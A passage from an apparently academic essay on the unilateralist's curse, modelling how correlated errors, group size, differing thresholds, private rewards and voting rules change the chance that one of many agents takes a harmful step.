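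1 − E[Φ((−V − √ρ C)/√(1 − ρ))^n]

Suppose ten naive agents can each take a harmful step with V = −1, and ρ = 0.5. If the shared evidence is discouraging (C = −1), each agent has a 0.8 percent chance of acting, and the chance that at least one acts is 8 percent. If the evidence is neutral (C = 0), these chances are 8 and 56 percent, and if it is encouraging (C = +1), they are 34 and 98 percent. Averaged over all values of C, the chance that at least one agent acts is 54 percent. The table gives the chance of harmful action for other cases.

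| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 45% | 37% | 28% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 70% | 54% | 37% | 16% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 99% | 84% | 55% | 16% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 96% | 69% | 16% |

Correlation between agents' errors slows the rise in the chance of harmful action as the group grows, but only perfect correlation stops it. When correlation is imperfect, each agent has some chance of making a private error large enough to outweigh C, whatever its value, and in a large enough group someone will make one. The chance of harmful action reaches one half with about eight agents when ρ is 0.5 and about fifty when ρ is 0.8.

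The expected number of agents who act doesn't depend on ρ, and among ten agents it is always 1.6. Correlation concentrates the mistakes on fewer steps, and a second mistake on the same step does no further damage. Suppose an analysis has a 0.5 percent chance of making a harmful step look safe. If a hundred naive scientists each do their own analysis, the chance that at least one is fooled is 39 percent, compared with 0.5 percent if they all rely on the same analysis.

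This is an instance of Slepian's lemma, which *A correlation inequality for the expectations of norms of stable vectors* summarises: the maximum of normal variables tends to be larger when they are less correlated. Negative correlation raises the risk further. If no two of four agents ever made the mistake at once, their chance of harmful action at V = −1 would be 4 × 15.87, or about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for independent errors. However, a proof in *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) implies that correlation can raise the chance that somebody passes a threshold to at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the chance under independence.

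Shared errors also make wrongful silence more common among naive agents. With ρ = 0.5, ten of them all miss a step with V = +1 about once in 200 cases, compared with once in a hundred million when their errors are independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates the same kind of correlation for 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time. The chance that all of them are wrong rises from about 5 in 100 million under independence to 0.05 percent when ρ is 0.2 and 1.5 percent when it is 0.5.

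### Correlated silence is weaker evidence

Careful agents treat their colleagues' silence as evidence against the step. If the colleagues share a source of error, they may all be silent for the same bad reason.

Under a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* analyses this rule by supposing that an outside power may have captured the court, an extreme case of shared error in which all the judges convict whatever the truth. A unanimous vote to convict may then be weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter, because a captured court would have no dissenter.

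The same formula applies to silent scientists. Suppose that k naive colleagues have signals of accuracy p, and that with probability ε a fault in their shared data gives them all bad signals whatever the state. The likelihood ratio of their silence is

[(1 − ε)(1 − p)^k + ε] / [(1 − ε)p^k + ε]

If each agent is 70 percent accurate and there is no such fault, the silence of nine colleagues is evidence of about 2,000 to 1 against the step. A 1 percent chance of the fault reduces this to 5 to 1. An agent with a good signal whose choice is decisive should then put the probability of the good state at 32 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

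Adding more silent colleagues can even weaken the evidence. In this example, the evidence from silence is strongest with five colleagues, at 14 to 1. With twenty, it is almost negligible, because a fault in the data has become the more likely explanation for the silence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe this effect in archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography in *Too good to be true*. They find that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach.

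The example requires a fault that affects the agent's colleagues but not the agent. If the fault would have given her a bad signal too, she can rule it out because her signal is good, just as a judge in Dewan's model who knows he is free can rule out a fully captured court. Usually the agent shares some of her colleagues' errors, as in the model with a common part C.

Game theorists have mostly not studied agents with correlated errors. Duggan and Martinelli list correlated signals as an issue for further work, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) observe in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that work on strategic voting assumes that private information is independent. One exception is *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, in which Peleg and Zamir (2010) allow any kind of dependence. They build on McLennan's result about groups with a common aim.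 That result doesn't require independent signals, so the best rule that careful agents can share is still an equilibrium when their errors are correlated.

The next table gives that rule for steps worth +1 or −1 with a threshold q of 0.5. The last column shows how often the same agents would err if they could average their estimates.

| Number of agents | Cutoff, ρ = 0 | Cutoff, ρ = 0.5 | Wrongful action, ρ = 0.5 | Wrongful silence, ρ = 0.5 | Either error if they averaged, ρ = 0.5 |
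|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 14.0% | 13.5% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.81 | 12.3% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 11.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 2.63 | 1.77 | 9.9% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Agents who share part of their error should each hold back less than agents whose errors are independent. The highest estimate stands out from the rest only because of private errors, which are smaller when part of the error is shared, so there is less overestimation to correct for.

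Agents who ignore the correlation between their errors are too cautious. If a hundred agents use the cutoff for independent errors, 2.63, when ρ is 0.5, they take only 0.9 percent of harmful steps but miss 43 percent of good ones, and on average they err more often than a lone agent. Assuming a correlation that doesn't exist is more dangerous. If a hundred agents use the cutoff for ρ = 0.5 when their errors are independent, they take about 25 percent of harmful steps, compared with 1.4 percent under the correct cutoff. An agent who is unsure of ρ therefore has some reason to assume it is low for a step like publishing the virus.

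### The floor under the group's error

A large enough group of careful agents makes almost no mistakes when their errors are normal and independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both of the group's error rates level off at 7.9 percent as it grows, and averaging the estimates does no better in the limit.

Someone who saw every estimate in an enormous group could average away the private errors and learn V + √ρ C exactly. But she could not separate V from C, because every estimate contains the same C. With a threshold of 0.5, the best she can do is to favour the step when the sum is positive. She is wrong whenever √ρ C points the wrong way and is larger than 1, which happens with probability

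Φ(−1/√ρ)

No voting rule can reduce the average of the two errors below 1.3 percent when ρ is 0.2, 7.9 percent when it is 0.5 or 13.2 percent when it is 0.8, because a voting rule can use only the agents' estimates. Bostrom and colleagues similarly point out that majority votes reduce a group's systematic bias only if the members' biases are at least partly independent.

A group can still reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If the scientists with the airborne virus set q at 0.9 and ρ is 0.5, a very large careful group takes 1.4 percent of harmful steps and misses 26 percent of good ones. To lower both figures, the group needs evidence that is free of the shared error, such as a new kind of experiment.

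Jury theorists reached the idea of a floor by way of majority voting. Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can be reliable without full independence. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his theorem as a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right:

d²/(σ² + d²)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes beyond half the jury, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows with the correlation between voters. If every voter is right 70 percent of the time and every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.05, the bound levels off at 79 percent as the jury grows. With independent votes, it approaches 100 percent. The bound is a minimum, and the majority may do much better. Negative correlation raises the bound, so voters who tend to make different mistakes help a jury, but they make a group of naive unilateralists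 more dangerous.

Other models attribute correlation to an opinion leader, whom each voter follows with probability π and otherwise ignores. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, credits the first such model to Boland, Proschan and Tong, and says that Berg (1993) extended it to weighted votes in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*. Karge shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². With two options and voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority's accuracy still approaches 100 percent as the jury grows if π is below 0.29 (a correlation below about 0.08). Above that level, the majority of a large jury is wrong whenever the leader is wrong.

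A good leader does not protect naive unilateralists in this way. Suppose that each of ten agents follows the leader half the time and her own signal otherwise, and that her signal wrongly favors a harmful step 30 percent of the time. When the leader correctly rejects such a step, each agent still acts with probability 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent, and at least one of the ten acts 80 percent of the time.

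Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters usually have common causes of error even if they never communicate. Their example is a panel of economists asked in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. If the published figures make banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will be wrong together. They call a problem easy if each voter is more likely than not to get it right, given everything that influences all the voters, and difficult if each is more likely to get it wrong. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy problems and wrong on difficult ones, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy. In the normal model with ρ = 0.5, a problem is difficult 7.9 percent of the time.

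Larger majorities provably do better if easy problems are suitably more common than difficult ones. Without that condition they can do worse. If voters are right 99 percent of the time on half of all problems and 49 percent on the other half, a single voter is right 74 percent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 50 percent of the time. Kaniovski (2008) finds another exception, in which enlarging a jury whose votes are positively correlated makes it less reliable up to a certain size and more reliable after that.

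### How many independent agents are there?

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of n agents has correlation ρ, their average estimate is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. This effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. When ρ is 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 and a hundred as 2.0.

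The formula requires an estimate of ρ, and one rough way to get it is to count shared sources. If each scientist averages ten equally good pieces of evidence, and five of the ten are the same for all the scientists, ρ is 0.5. Advisers and training count as sources too, but a scientist who consults three advisers relying on the same dataset has only one source for whatever it contains. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model the correlation between judges as a function of five factors and find that the correlation among the cues the judges use is central.

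Past judgments give a more direct measure of shared error. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined 28 expert panels that had answered questions with known answers, and recorded whether each expert's estimate was too high or too low. The average correlation was about 0.55 among eight experts on the dispersion of pollutants and 0.32 among five property investment managers. They could reject independence in only about half of the panels, mostly those with many test questions, so the other panels may have had too little data. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed the whole database from which these panels came. Where experts were correlated, models that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts.

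Even an accurate effective number can mislead, because it describes the average estimate, while unilateral action depends on the highest one. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred naive agents have an effective number of 2.0. Two independent agents would take a step with V = −1 29 percent of the time, but the hundred agents take it 84 percent of the time, about as often as 11 independent agents would. The equivalent number of independent agents is larger for more harmful steps. It is 21 at V = −2, where the hundred agents act 38 percent of the time, and 43 at V = −3, where they act 5.7 percent of the time.

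The number rises with the harm because a normally distributed common error is rarely large enough on its own to make a very bad step look good. Usually at least one of the hundred agents must also have a large private error, and any of them could. If the main danger is instead a rare fault in a shared dataset that makes even a terrible step look safe to everyone, the agents make the same mistake on the worst steps and the number falls towards one.

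A new member from a different background therefore makes a committee less likely to take a harmful step, but makes a naive group more likely to take one. Suppose nine scientists rely entirely on the same analysis, and a tenth has an equally good but independent one. If they decide by giving the two analyses equal weight, the tenth scientist reduces their error rate on steps worth +1 or −1 from 15.9 to 7.9 percent. If each can publish alone and follows her own estimate, the tenth scientist raises the chance of a harmful publication, worth −1, from 15.9 to 29.2 percent.

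## Unknown group size, different standards and private rewards

A careful agent can't work out how often to act on a good signal without knowing the number of agents, n, because the answer depends on how many others are staying silent. So far the agents have known n, shared one threshold for acting and had no personal stake in it. These assumptions may all be false for scientists in rival laboratories who hold the same dangerous result.

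The examples below use large groups of agents whose signals take one of two values and are correct 70 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.5 unless stated otherwise. If these agents know how many of them there are, the group takes 47 percent of harmful steps and misses 23 percent of good ones.

### Misjudging the number of agents

In a large group of n agents, each agent should act on about 2.12/n of her good signals. If everyone believes the group is half its true size, each acts twice as often as she should, and the expected number of actors doubles in both states. The table shows the results of this and other mistakes.

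| True number compared with the agents' belief | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 6% | 86% | 46% |
| Half | 27% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct | 47% | 23% | 35% |
| Twice | 72% | 5% | 39% |
| Ten times | 99.8% | below 0.1% | 50% |

An agent who doesn't know that anyone else has the result will assume that n is 1 and act whenever their own signal is good. A hundred such agents behave exactly like a hundred naive ones, however well each reasons. Some can guess that others have the result too, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did when he noticed in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, but guessing how many is harder.

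When the two errors are equally bad, it makes little difference whether agents guess the size of their group too high or too low, but with the airborne virus, guessing too low is much worse. In the earlier case with a threshold of 0.9 and signals that are 95 percent accurate, a large careful group publishes 4.1 percent of harmful results. If there are ten times as many scientists as they believe, they publish 34 percent, and the expected loss rises from 0.041 to 0.153. If there are a tenth as many, the loss rises only to 0.048. Scientists who are unsure of their number therefore have good reason to guess high when publication could be disastrous.

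Even with better evidence, agents who underestimate their number take many more harmful steps. With normally distributed errors and a threshold of 0.5, a hundred agents take 1.4 percent of harmful steps if they know their number, but 43 percent if they think there are only ten.

### When the number is random

An agent who knows that she doesn't know n can average over the possible group sizes, but she should first multiply the prior probability of each size by that size, to account for her own presence in the group. Milchtaich's *Random-Player Games* gives an example of a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical ones. Someone who finds herself in the game should put the odds that there are other players at a million to one, because the larger group contains a million times as many people who could be her.

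Suppose that either 25 or 100 scientists have the result, with equal prior probability. A scientist who has the result should think the larger group four times as likely as the smaller one. But her choice is more likely to be decisive in the smaller group, because fewer colleagues could act. Under the best shared rule, which accounts for both effects, she acts on 3.2 percent of her good signals, compared with 8.5 percent if she knew there were 25 scientists and 2.1 percent if she knew there were 100.

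That rate is too low for the smaller group, which misses 57 percent of good steps, and too high for the larger one, which takes 62 percent of harmful ones. The average error is 38 percent, about three percentage points more than if the scientists knew the size of their group.

The calculation is simplest when the number of agents follows a Poisson distribution, as in the Poisson games that the economist Roger Myerson introduced to study large elections. Milchtaich shows that this is the only distribution for which a player learns nothing about the number of other players from being in the game. If agents act independently, the number who act also follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody else acts is then exactly e^(−λ), which was only an approximation when n was fixed.

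The limits of 47 and 23 percent therefore hold exactly for any expected number of agents above 2.12. A group expected to have three members makes the same errors as one expected to have a thousand. The smaller group does, however, have a 5 percent chance of being empty, in which case nobody can take the step even if it is good. If the expected number is below 2.12, every agent can follow her impression.

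At a threshold of 0.5, Poisson uncertainty about group size also removes the equilibrium in which everyone acts regardless of their signals, because agents can no longer be certain that somebody else will act.

### When the number depends on the state

The number of people who find a result may depend on whether it is harmful or useful. More laboratories will probably discover a dangerous method that needs only common equipment than one that needs rare skills, and the first kind is also easier to misuse. But a promising line of research may attract more scientists than a worthless one. *Extended Poisson Games and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Myerson, 1994) allows for this dependence by letting the expected number of players vary with an unknown state of the world.

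Let R be the expected number of agents in the good state divided by the expected number in the bad state. An agent who finds herself able to act should multiply her odds that the step is good by R. *Information aggregation in Poisson elections* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2022) uses the same correction for voters, who learn about the state from the fact that they are taking part.

R also changes the expected number of actors. Agents with good signals are R × p/(1 − p) times as numerous in the good state as in the bad one. Both changes have the same effect as multiplying the strength of a good signal, M, by R, so the earlier formula becomes

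λB = ln(RM(1 − q)/q) / (RM − 1), with λG = RMλB

With 70 percent accuracy, M is 7/3. The next table gives the results for a large group whose agents act only on good signals.

| Expected number in the good state compared with the bad | Probability of the good state, given a good signal and one's own presence | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 82% | 34% | 14% |
| Equal | 70% | 47% | 23% |
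| Half | 54% | 60% | 34% |
| One third | 44% | 0% | 100% |

Both errors become less common when useful results have more discoverers. They become more common when harmful results do, until RM falls below 1. Below 1, an agent with a good signal should stay silent even if nobody else would ever act. A large group can't do better by adopting a different shared rule, because any rule that leads to action produces more actors in the bad state than in the good one.

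In *A Common-Value Auction with State-Dependent Participation*, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2021) found the same threshold in auctions where bidders don't know how many rivals they have and that number depends on the object's value. If the likelihood ratio of the best possible signal multiplied by the participation ratio is above 1, the winning bid in a large auction tends to be higher when the object is valuable. If the product is below 1, the winning bid is almost certainly the same whether or not the object is valuable, so the price gives no information about the object's value. The bidders' private signals are informative in both cases, but in the second case the effect of the number of bidders outweighs them.

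Universal action can also return as an equilibrium when R is below 1. Suppose an average of two scientists have the result in the good state and four in the bad one, and all of them publish it. A scientist is then decisive only if nobody else has the result. The chance of that is 13.5 percent in the good state and 1.8 percent in the bad one, so she is 7.4 times as likely to be decisive in the good state. Even after she allows for a bad signal and for her own presence, the odds are 1.6 to 1 that publication would do good, so she and everyone else should publish.

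Ekmekci and Lauermann call the equivalent effect in elections a "participation curse". A voter is more likely to be decisive when fewer people vote, and if expected turnout depends on the state of the world, there are equilibria in which most people vote as if they were in the state with fewer voters. A large electorate then almost always chooses the policy that suits that state, even when it is not the true state. In the scientists' case, the more discoverers a harmful result tends to have, the more firmly a scientist whose choice is decisive will conclude that her own result is harmless.

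Agents have to be careful about what they infer from being in a position to act. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people can't take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A scientist who continued with a project because her own early results were encouraging shouldn't count her presence as evidence on top of those results. Lauermann and Wolinsky make the corresponding point about auctions, where a bidder's entry adds no information beyond the signal that led her to enter. The scientist should still count those who dropped out among her silent colleagues, since discouraging evidence may be why they left.

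### When agents have different thresholds

Agents can share an aim and the same evidence and still disagree about how sure they need to be before acting. One scientist might publish at 40 percent confidence and another only at 60. If each knows the other's threshold, the second should leave the decision to the first. Her choice matters only when the first has seen a bad signal and stayed silent. That bad signal cancels her own good one, so the chance that publication would do good is 50 percent, which is below her threshold. The first scientist therefore decides alone and makes each type of error 30 percent of the time.

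Identical agents had no way to arrange this division of roles. Adding more cautious scientists doesn't change the outcome, since they hold back too. But a second willing scientist raises wrongful action to 51 percent, and as more willing scientists join, the group approaches the limit for a threshold of 0.4, which is 61 percent wrongful action and 11 percent wrongful silence. The cautious scientists don't affect this result, however many there are, because they can only refrain from acting, which they already do.

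Usually agents won't know one another's thresholds. Suppose each agent's threshold is private and equally likely to take any value between 0.3 and 0.7. In equilibrium, agents with thresholds below some cutoff act on their good signals, and the others never act. Nobody needs to randomise, because the differences in thresholds already make each agent's behaviour uncertain to the others. An agent whose threshold is exactly at the cutoff would be indifferent between acting on a good signal and not acting if her choice were decisive. The cutoff falls as the group grows.

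| Number of agents | Highest threshold at which an agent acts | Share of agents who would act on a good signal | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 28% | 59% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.32 | 4% | 70% | 6% |
| Limit | 0.30 | 0% | 72% | 5% |

With ten agents, the most willing 28 percent make the decision, and with a hundred, the most willing 4 percent do. The average threshold is 0.5 throughout, but a very large group behaves as if everyone had a threshold of 0.3. In the naive form of the curse, the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides. Careful reasoning corrects for that, but the agent most tolerant of the risk then decides, and agents cannot correct for a difference in values by drawing inferences from others' silence.

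Feddersen and Pesendorfer extended their jury result to jurors with different standards of proof. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant still doesn't fall below a fixed positive level as the jury grows. For altruists, this means that the chance of wrongful silence doesn't fall to zero. In the last row of the table, it is 5 percent. This result holds only if even the most willing agents have thresholds above some fixed positive level. If thresholds can be arbitrarily close to zero, a large enough group will contain people who would act on almost any evidence. As the group grows, the chance of wrongful silence then falls to zero and the chance of wrongful action approaches 100 percent.

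### Private rewards for acting

Scientists win honours and prizes for originality and for being first, as Bostrom and colleagues note, so even a well-meaning scientist has a personal reason to publish. Let b be the value of this reward to the agent, on the same scale as the losses. The agent receives b whenever she acts, whether or not she is decisive. With a threshold of 0.5, either group error is a loss of 0.5.

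Consider an agent with a good signal, who puts the probability of the good state at 0.7. If nobody else acts, her action prevents a loss of 0.5 in the good state, which contributes 0.7 × 0.5 × e^(−λG) to her expected gain. In the bad state, it causes a loss of 0.5, which subtracts 0.3 × 0.5 × e^(−λB). She is indifferent between acting and staying silent when

0.35e^(−λG) − 0.15e^(−λB) + b = 0

Since λG is 7/3 times λB, this can be rewritten as

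b = 0.15e^(−λB) − 0.35e^(−7λB/3)

The right side is zero when λB is 0.64, the value without a reward. It rises to a maximum of about 0.024 when λB is twice as large, at 1.27, and then falls towards zero. If b is above that maximum, no value of λB makes the agent indifferent, so the restrained equilibrium disappears and every agent with a good signal always wants to act. In a large group, someone will then almost certainly act, so an agent with a bad signal has almost no chance of causing harm by acting too, and the reward is enough to make her do so.

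The next table includes costs of acting, which are negative values of b.

| Private payoff from acting | Expected number of actors in the bad state, λB | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.19 | 17% | 64% |
| −0.05 | 0.35 | 29% | 45% |
| 0 | 0.64 | 47% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 53% | 17% |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.024 | 1.23 | 71% | 6% |
| 0.03 | no limit | 100% | 0% |

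A reward of 0.024 is only about 5 percent of the loss from an error. It would have no effect on a lone agent, who acts on a bad signal only if the reward is above 0.2. In a group, an agent holds back mainly because she alone might cause the harm. That becomes less likely as others become more willing to act, while the reward stays the same. With a reward b of 0.03, agents can still hold back in a group of nine but not ten.

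Smaller rewards leave the restrained equilibrium in place, but with a tipping point above it. When b is 0.01, for example, λB is 0.75 in equilibrium and the tipping point is 2.64. If the agents came to expect more actors than that in the bad state, each would do better to act on every good signal, and restraint would collapse. The equilibrium and the tipping point move closer together as b rises, and they meet when b reaches its maximum.

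Any reward also makes universal action an equilibrium in a large enough group. If everybody else is certain to act, an agent loses nothing by joining in and gains b. Uncertainty about who else is present no longer prevents this, because the expected harm from joining in shrinks as the group grows. With a Poisson number of agents, an agent with a bad signal expects to do harm of 0.2e^(−n) by acting when everyone else acts. If the reward is a thousandth of the loss from an error, universal action is an equilibrium once the expected number of agents is above six. If it is a billionth, twenty are enough.

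When the private reward b is tiny, the restrained equilibrium hardly changes, so twenty scientists who expect one another to hold back still have good reason not to release a catastrophic virus. But if each comes to expect all the others to publish, concern for the common good gives them little reason to hold back, because they expect the harm to happen anyway.

Credit for a discovery usually goes to whoever publishes first, so each person is less likely to receive it when many act. If everyone who acts is equally likely to get the credit, the largest prize compatible with restraint rises from 0.024 to about 0.066. Universal action remains an equilibrium in large groups because an agent's chance of winning falls only in proportion to 1/n, while her chance of being decisive falls exponentially. With a prize worth a thousandth of the loss from an error, the expected number of agents required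 for this rises from six to about eight.

### Costs and the volunteer's dilemma

Acting can also leave the agent worse off, through the work involved, legal risk or damage to her reputation. A private loss of 0.05 reduces wrongful action from 47 to 29 percent but raises wrongful silence from 23 to 45 percent. The average error rises slightly, from 35 to 37 percent, not counting the loss itself. Any private loss also rules out universal action, because nobody would accept a loss to take a step that somebody else is certain to take. Above 0.2, the loss exceeds what even a lone agent with a good signal expects to achieve, so nobody acts.

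The burden of acting can by itself make each person less likely to act in a larger group, even if everyone knows the action is good. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one volunteer can provide a benefit for everyone. Each player would volunteer if nobody else did, but would rather someone else did it. Diekmann connects each player's lower chance of volunteering in larger groups to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for people's tendency to leave a task to others who could also do it.

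Let v be the benefit to each player and c the cost of volunteering. A player is indifferent when the chance that none of the other n − 1 volunteers, multiplied by v, equals c. In the symmetric equilibrium, each therefore volunteers with probability

1 − (c/v)^(1/(n − 1))

If the cost of volunteering (c) is 40 percent of the benefit (v), each player volunteers 60 percent of the time in a group of two, 10 percent in a group of ten and 0.9 percent in a group of a hundred. The chance that nobody volunteers rises from 16 to 36 and then to almost 40 percent. As the group grows, this chance approaches c/v and the expected number of volunteers approaches ln(v/c), about 0.92 in this example.

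Careful altruists follow the same pattern in the good state, but they hold back because others' inaction makes them doubt that the step is good, whereas the volunteers hold back to spare themselves effort. In the volunteer's dilemma, acting is never harmful, so a naive group whose members always acted would waste effort but always provide the benefit.

Uncertainty about group size makes people more willing to volunteer. Hillenbrand and Winter (2017), in *Volunteering under Population Uncertainty*, prove that spreading out the possible group sizes around the same average raises or leaves unchanged each player's equilibrium chance of volunteering. The possibility of being alone strengthens a player's reason to volunteer by more than the possibility of a large group weakens it. Uncertainty also increased volunteering in their experiment with 438 participants, where a volunteer gave every member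 of the group 10 euros at a personal cost of 4 or 5 euros. At a cost of 4 euros, the predicted rate of volunteering was 36 percent in groups known to have three members and 58 percent when the group was equally likely to have one, three or five.

Doubt about whether a step is good and a personal loss from acting reinforce each other. A large group that knew a step was good would still fail to act 10 percent of the time if each agent who acted lost 0.05. With doubt but no personal loss, careful agents miss 23 percent of good steps. With both, they miss 45 percent, more than the sum of the two figures.

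## Voting, delegation, talking and waiting as the group grows

So far, the agents could not coordinate before one of them acted. A group that can agree on a procedure does better, and under some procedures its mistakes almost disappear as the group grows. Unless stated otherwise, the comparisons below assume independent signals that are right 70 percent of the time and a threshold of 0.5. Under these assumptions, a large group of careful agents without coordination takes 47 percent of harmful steps and misses 23 percent of good ones, an average error of 35 percent.

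### Putting one agent in charge

The simplest procedure is to let one agent decide, so each type of error stays at 30 percent however large the group is. For three or more agents, this works better than the best rule they could all share.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the idea with a norm under which the tallest person able to take the step decides. The others may still think she is wrong, as long as they don't act on it. The paper's slogan for such norms is "comply in action, defy in thought".

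Sometimes it is best to have more than one decider. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, studied groups whose members share an aim and receive two-valued signals. They show that in the best arrangement some members follow their signals and the rest always vote the same way, provided that a good signal never makes anyone less likely to vote in favour. Applied to unilateral action, this means that a few agents follow their impressions and the others never act. With a threshold of 0.5, one decider and two do equally well. With a threshold of 0.1, where missing a good step is nine times as bad as taking a harmful one, the best number is four, however many other agents there are.

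The same idea explains why agents who can't coordinate do worse. In a large group, each agent acts on about 2.12/n of her good signals, as if she had appointed herself a decider with that probability. The group then has no decider 12 percent of the time and three or more 36 percent of the time, and both cases produce more mistakes than having one or two deciders.

Delegation helps even more in the earlier airborne virus example. A single decider withholds 5 percent of useful results, compared with 42 percent when ten careful scientists decide separately, and publishes only slightly more of the harmful ones.

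When the tallest member decides for everyone, the group depends entirely on her judgment. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this norm gives no protection against her biases, and they doubt that people would accept it. The norm also leaves everyone else's evidence unused, so the group gains nothing from having more members.

### Majority votes

A majority vote uses all the evidence. Each agent votes for the step if her signal is good, and the step goes ahead only if more than half are in favour. The next table compares average errors.

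| Number of agents | Careful agents, no coordination | One decider | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 33% | 30% | 16% |
| 11 | 34% | 30% | 8% |
| 25 | 35% | 30% | 2% |

Adding two members to the vote removes roughly a fifth of the remaining mistakes each time. If the members share a source of error, however, adding more of them can't reduce mistakes below the level that error causes.

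A vote doesn't take away anyone's ability to act, so it works only if the losing side abides by the result. Agents with shared aims have good reason to do so. Suppose eleven scientists vote six to five against publishing. A scientist on the losing side had a good signal, but she now knows there were six bad signals and five good ones. That puts the probability of the good state at 30 percent, which is below her threshold, so she no longer wants to publish. If she hears only that the vote failed, without the count, the probability is lower still, at 12 percent, because most defeats are by wider margins.

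This reasoning holds only if the scientists share the same threshold for publishing. One who would publish at 25 percent confidence would still want to after losing a vote six to five. A small private reward does less damage with a vote than without one. If the others abide by the result, publishing after a close defeat carries an expected loss of 0.2, far more than the reward of 0.03 that was enough to make restraint collapse in a group of ten without a vote.

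One agent who ignores the vote can undo most of its benefit. Suppose eleven agents vote and abide by the result, while a twelfth acts whenever her own signal is good. The group then takes 35 percent of harmful steps instead of 8 percent. Adding voters can't bring this below 30 percent, the outsider's own error rate. With two such outsiders, the minimum is 51 percent.

Bostrom and colleagues consider five nations that could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that excluding the fifth nation from the vote may be fairer, since the others are giving up some of their freedom to decide, and may encourage nations to accept such votes. In the two-signal model, the group takes 36 percent of harmful steps and misses 10 percent of good ones whether or not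 the fifth nation votes. Its vote could matter only when it had a bad signal, because with a good signal it would go ahead anyway. With a bad signal, it would vote no, and the project would need three votes from the other four, which is also the majority required when only those four vote.

There is also a case for letting more people vote. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an initiative that two of the three agents able to undertake it favour, while almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They see both moral and epistemic reasons for a wider electorate. In the model, a voter's signal is equally useful whether or not she could act herself. If three scientists can publish, adding eight outsiders with equally good, independent signals to the vote reduces the error rate from 22 to 8 percent.

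A simple majority can still be the wrong standard. With a threshold of 0.9, the group needs at least three more good signals than bad ones, so eleven agents should require seven votes. They would then take 2 percent of harmful steps and miss 21 percent of good ones.

Majority voting can also fail when encouraging evidence is common whether the option is good or bad. Mossel and Tamuz (2013), in *Making Consensus Tractable*, give the example of a committee interviewing a job candidate. Each member has a 90 percent chance of being impressed by a good candidate and a 60 percent chance of being impressed by a bad one. If members vote by their impressions, a large committee will almost always accept bad candidates. A second vote corrects this, because members who see that about 60 percent voted in favour can infer that the candidate is bad. Mossel and Tamuz prove that repeated open votes always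 end in unanimity. In a large group, the second round is already almost certain to produce the right decision.

### Requiring a fraction, or a fixed number

Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that under majority rule, or any other rule requiring a fixed fraction of the votes short of unanimity, the probabilities of both errors approach zero as the group grows, even though jurors vote strategically. For altruists, this covers any rule that requires a fixed fraction of the group, such as a quarter or two thirds, to favour the step.

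The next table shows their equilibrium for twelve agents. When the rule requires few votes, agents who get a good signal vote for the step only some of the time, because one extra vote may be enough to cause a harmful step.

| Votes needed out of 12 | Share of good signals that lead to a vote for the step | Wrongful action | Wrongful silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 35% | 36% | 17% |
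| 3 | 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 4 | 69% | 22% | 9% |
| 6 | 100% | 12% | 4% |
| 7 | 100% | 4% | 12% |

If all twelve agents must agree, any one of them can block the step. This swaps the two error rates in the first row, giving 21 percent wrongful action and 48 percent wrongful silence.

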